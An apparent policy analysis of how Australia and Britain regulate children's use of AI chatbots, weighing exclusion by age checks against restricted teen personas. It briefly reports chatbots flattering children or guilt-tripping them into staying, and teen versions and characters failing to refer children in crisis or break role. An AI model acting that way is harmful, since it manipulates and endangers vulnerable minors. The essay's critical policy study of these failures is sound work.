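Since December 2025, Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on social media platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, but it mainly restricts what chatbots may show children. The chatbot rules are in industry codes that eSafety, the online safety regulator, registered in September 2025. The codes took effect in March 2026 and require companion services to keep sexual content and material encouraging suicide or self-harm away from minors. A 14-year-old may still use a companion chatbot, and a platonic character that says it missed the child would not obviously break the codes.

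Britain is copying Australia's social media ban. Smalley reports that the government published regulations on 8 December 2026 that would bar under-16s from the main platforms from May 2027 and require "highly effective age checks". The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults won't need a new check, for example if a credit card is linked to their account or the account is more than 16 years old. The second exemption would be little use for chatbots, because the oldest ChatGPT accounts won't reach that age until 2038.

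British law on chatbots is less complete. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its content, but not one that only generates its own replies, according to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Companies offering equally risky companion chatbots can therefore have different duties. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close this gap, and they are consulting until 26 January 2027 on how to use it. Companies in breach would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

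That consultation concerns illegal content, so it wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering a child or making her feel guilty for leaving. The restrictions on romantic role-play and "intimate functionalities" that the government announced in June address personas more directly. The government has not proposed to keep children off chatbots altogether. That would be a very large undertaking, because eight in ten British children use them, compared with two thirds of adults (Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026)).

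### Excluding children or restricting the persona

A regulator can test whether a 15-year-old gets in much more easily than whether a chatbot says the right thing in every conversation. Exclusion also has the advantage of not depending on a company's ability to build a safe version. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). In October, Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation report that ChatGPT for Teens had not reliably referred teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional.

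But exclusion gives children a stronger reason to lie. In the worked example, the 10,000 children the check misses get the adult version under either policy. If the service has a decent version for teenagers, the other 90,000 can use it without lying about their age. If the service shuts them out and one in ten finds a way past the check, another 9,000 will be talking to characters set up for adults. Others may move to apps with no safeguards. A restricted persona keeps more children on a service where the company knows their age and can respond accordingly, so long as its safeguards work.

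Excluding minors therefore makes most sense for products that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, because little of value to a child would remain without those features. The case is weakest for general assistants, which children also use for schoolwork and information. Restricting the persona and handling crises better would take much less away from these children than excluding them would.

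Platforms full of platonic characters fall between the two. A version for teenagers could still let them tell stories and rehearse difficult conversations, but a company should first have to show that its characters will break role when a child is in danger. Character.AI's characters still failed to do this when Liao and colleagues tested them in 2026. Keeping minors away from those characters was reasonable, even though some of the children probably found something worse.
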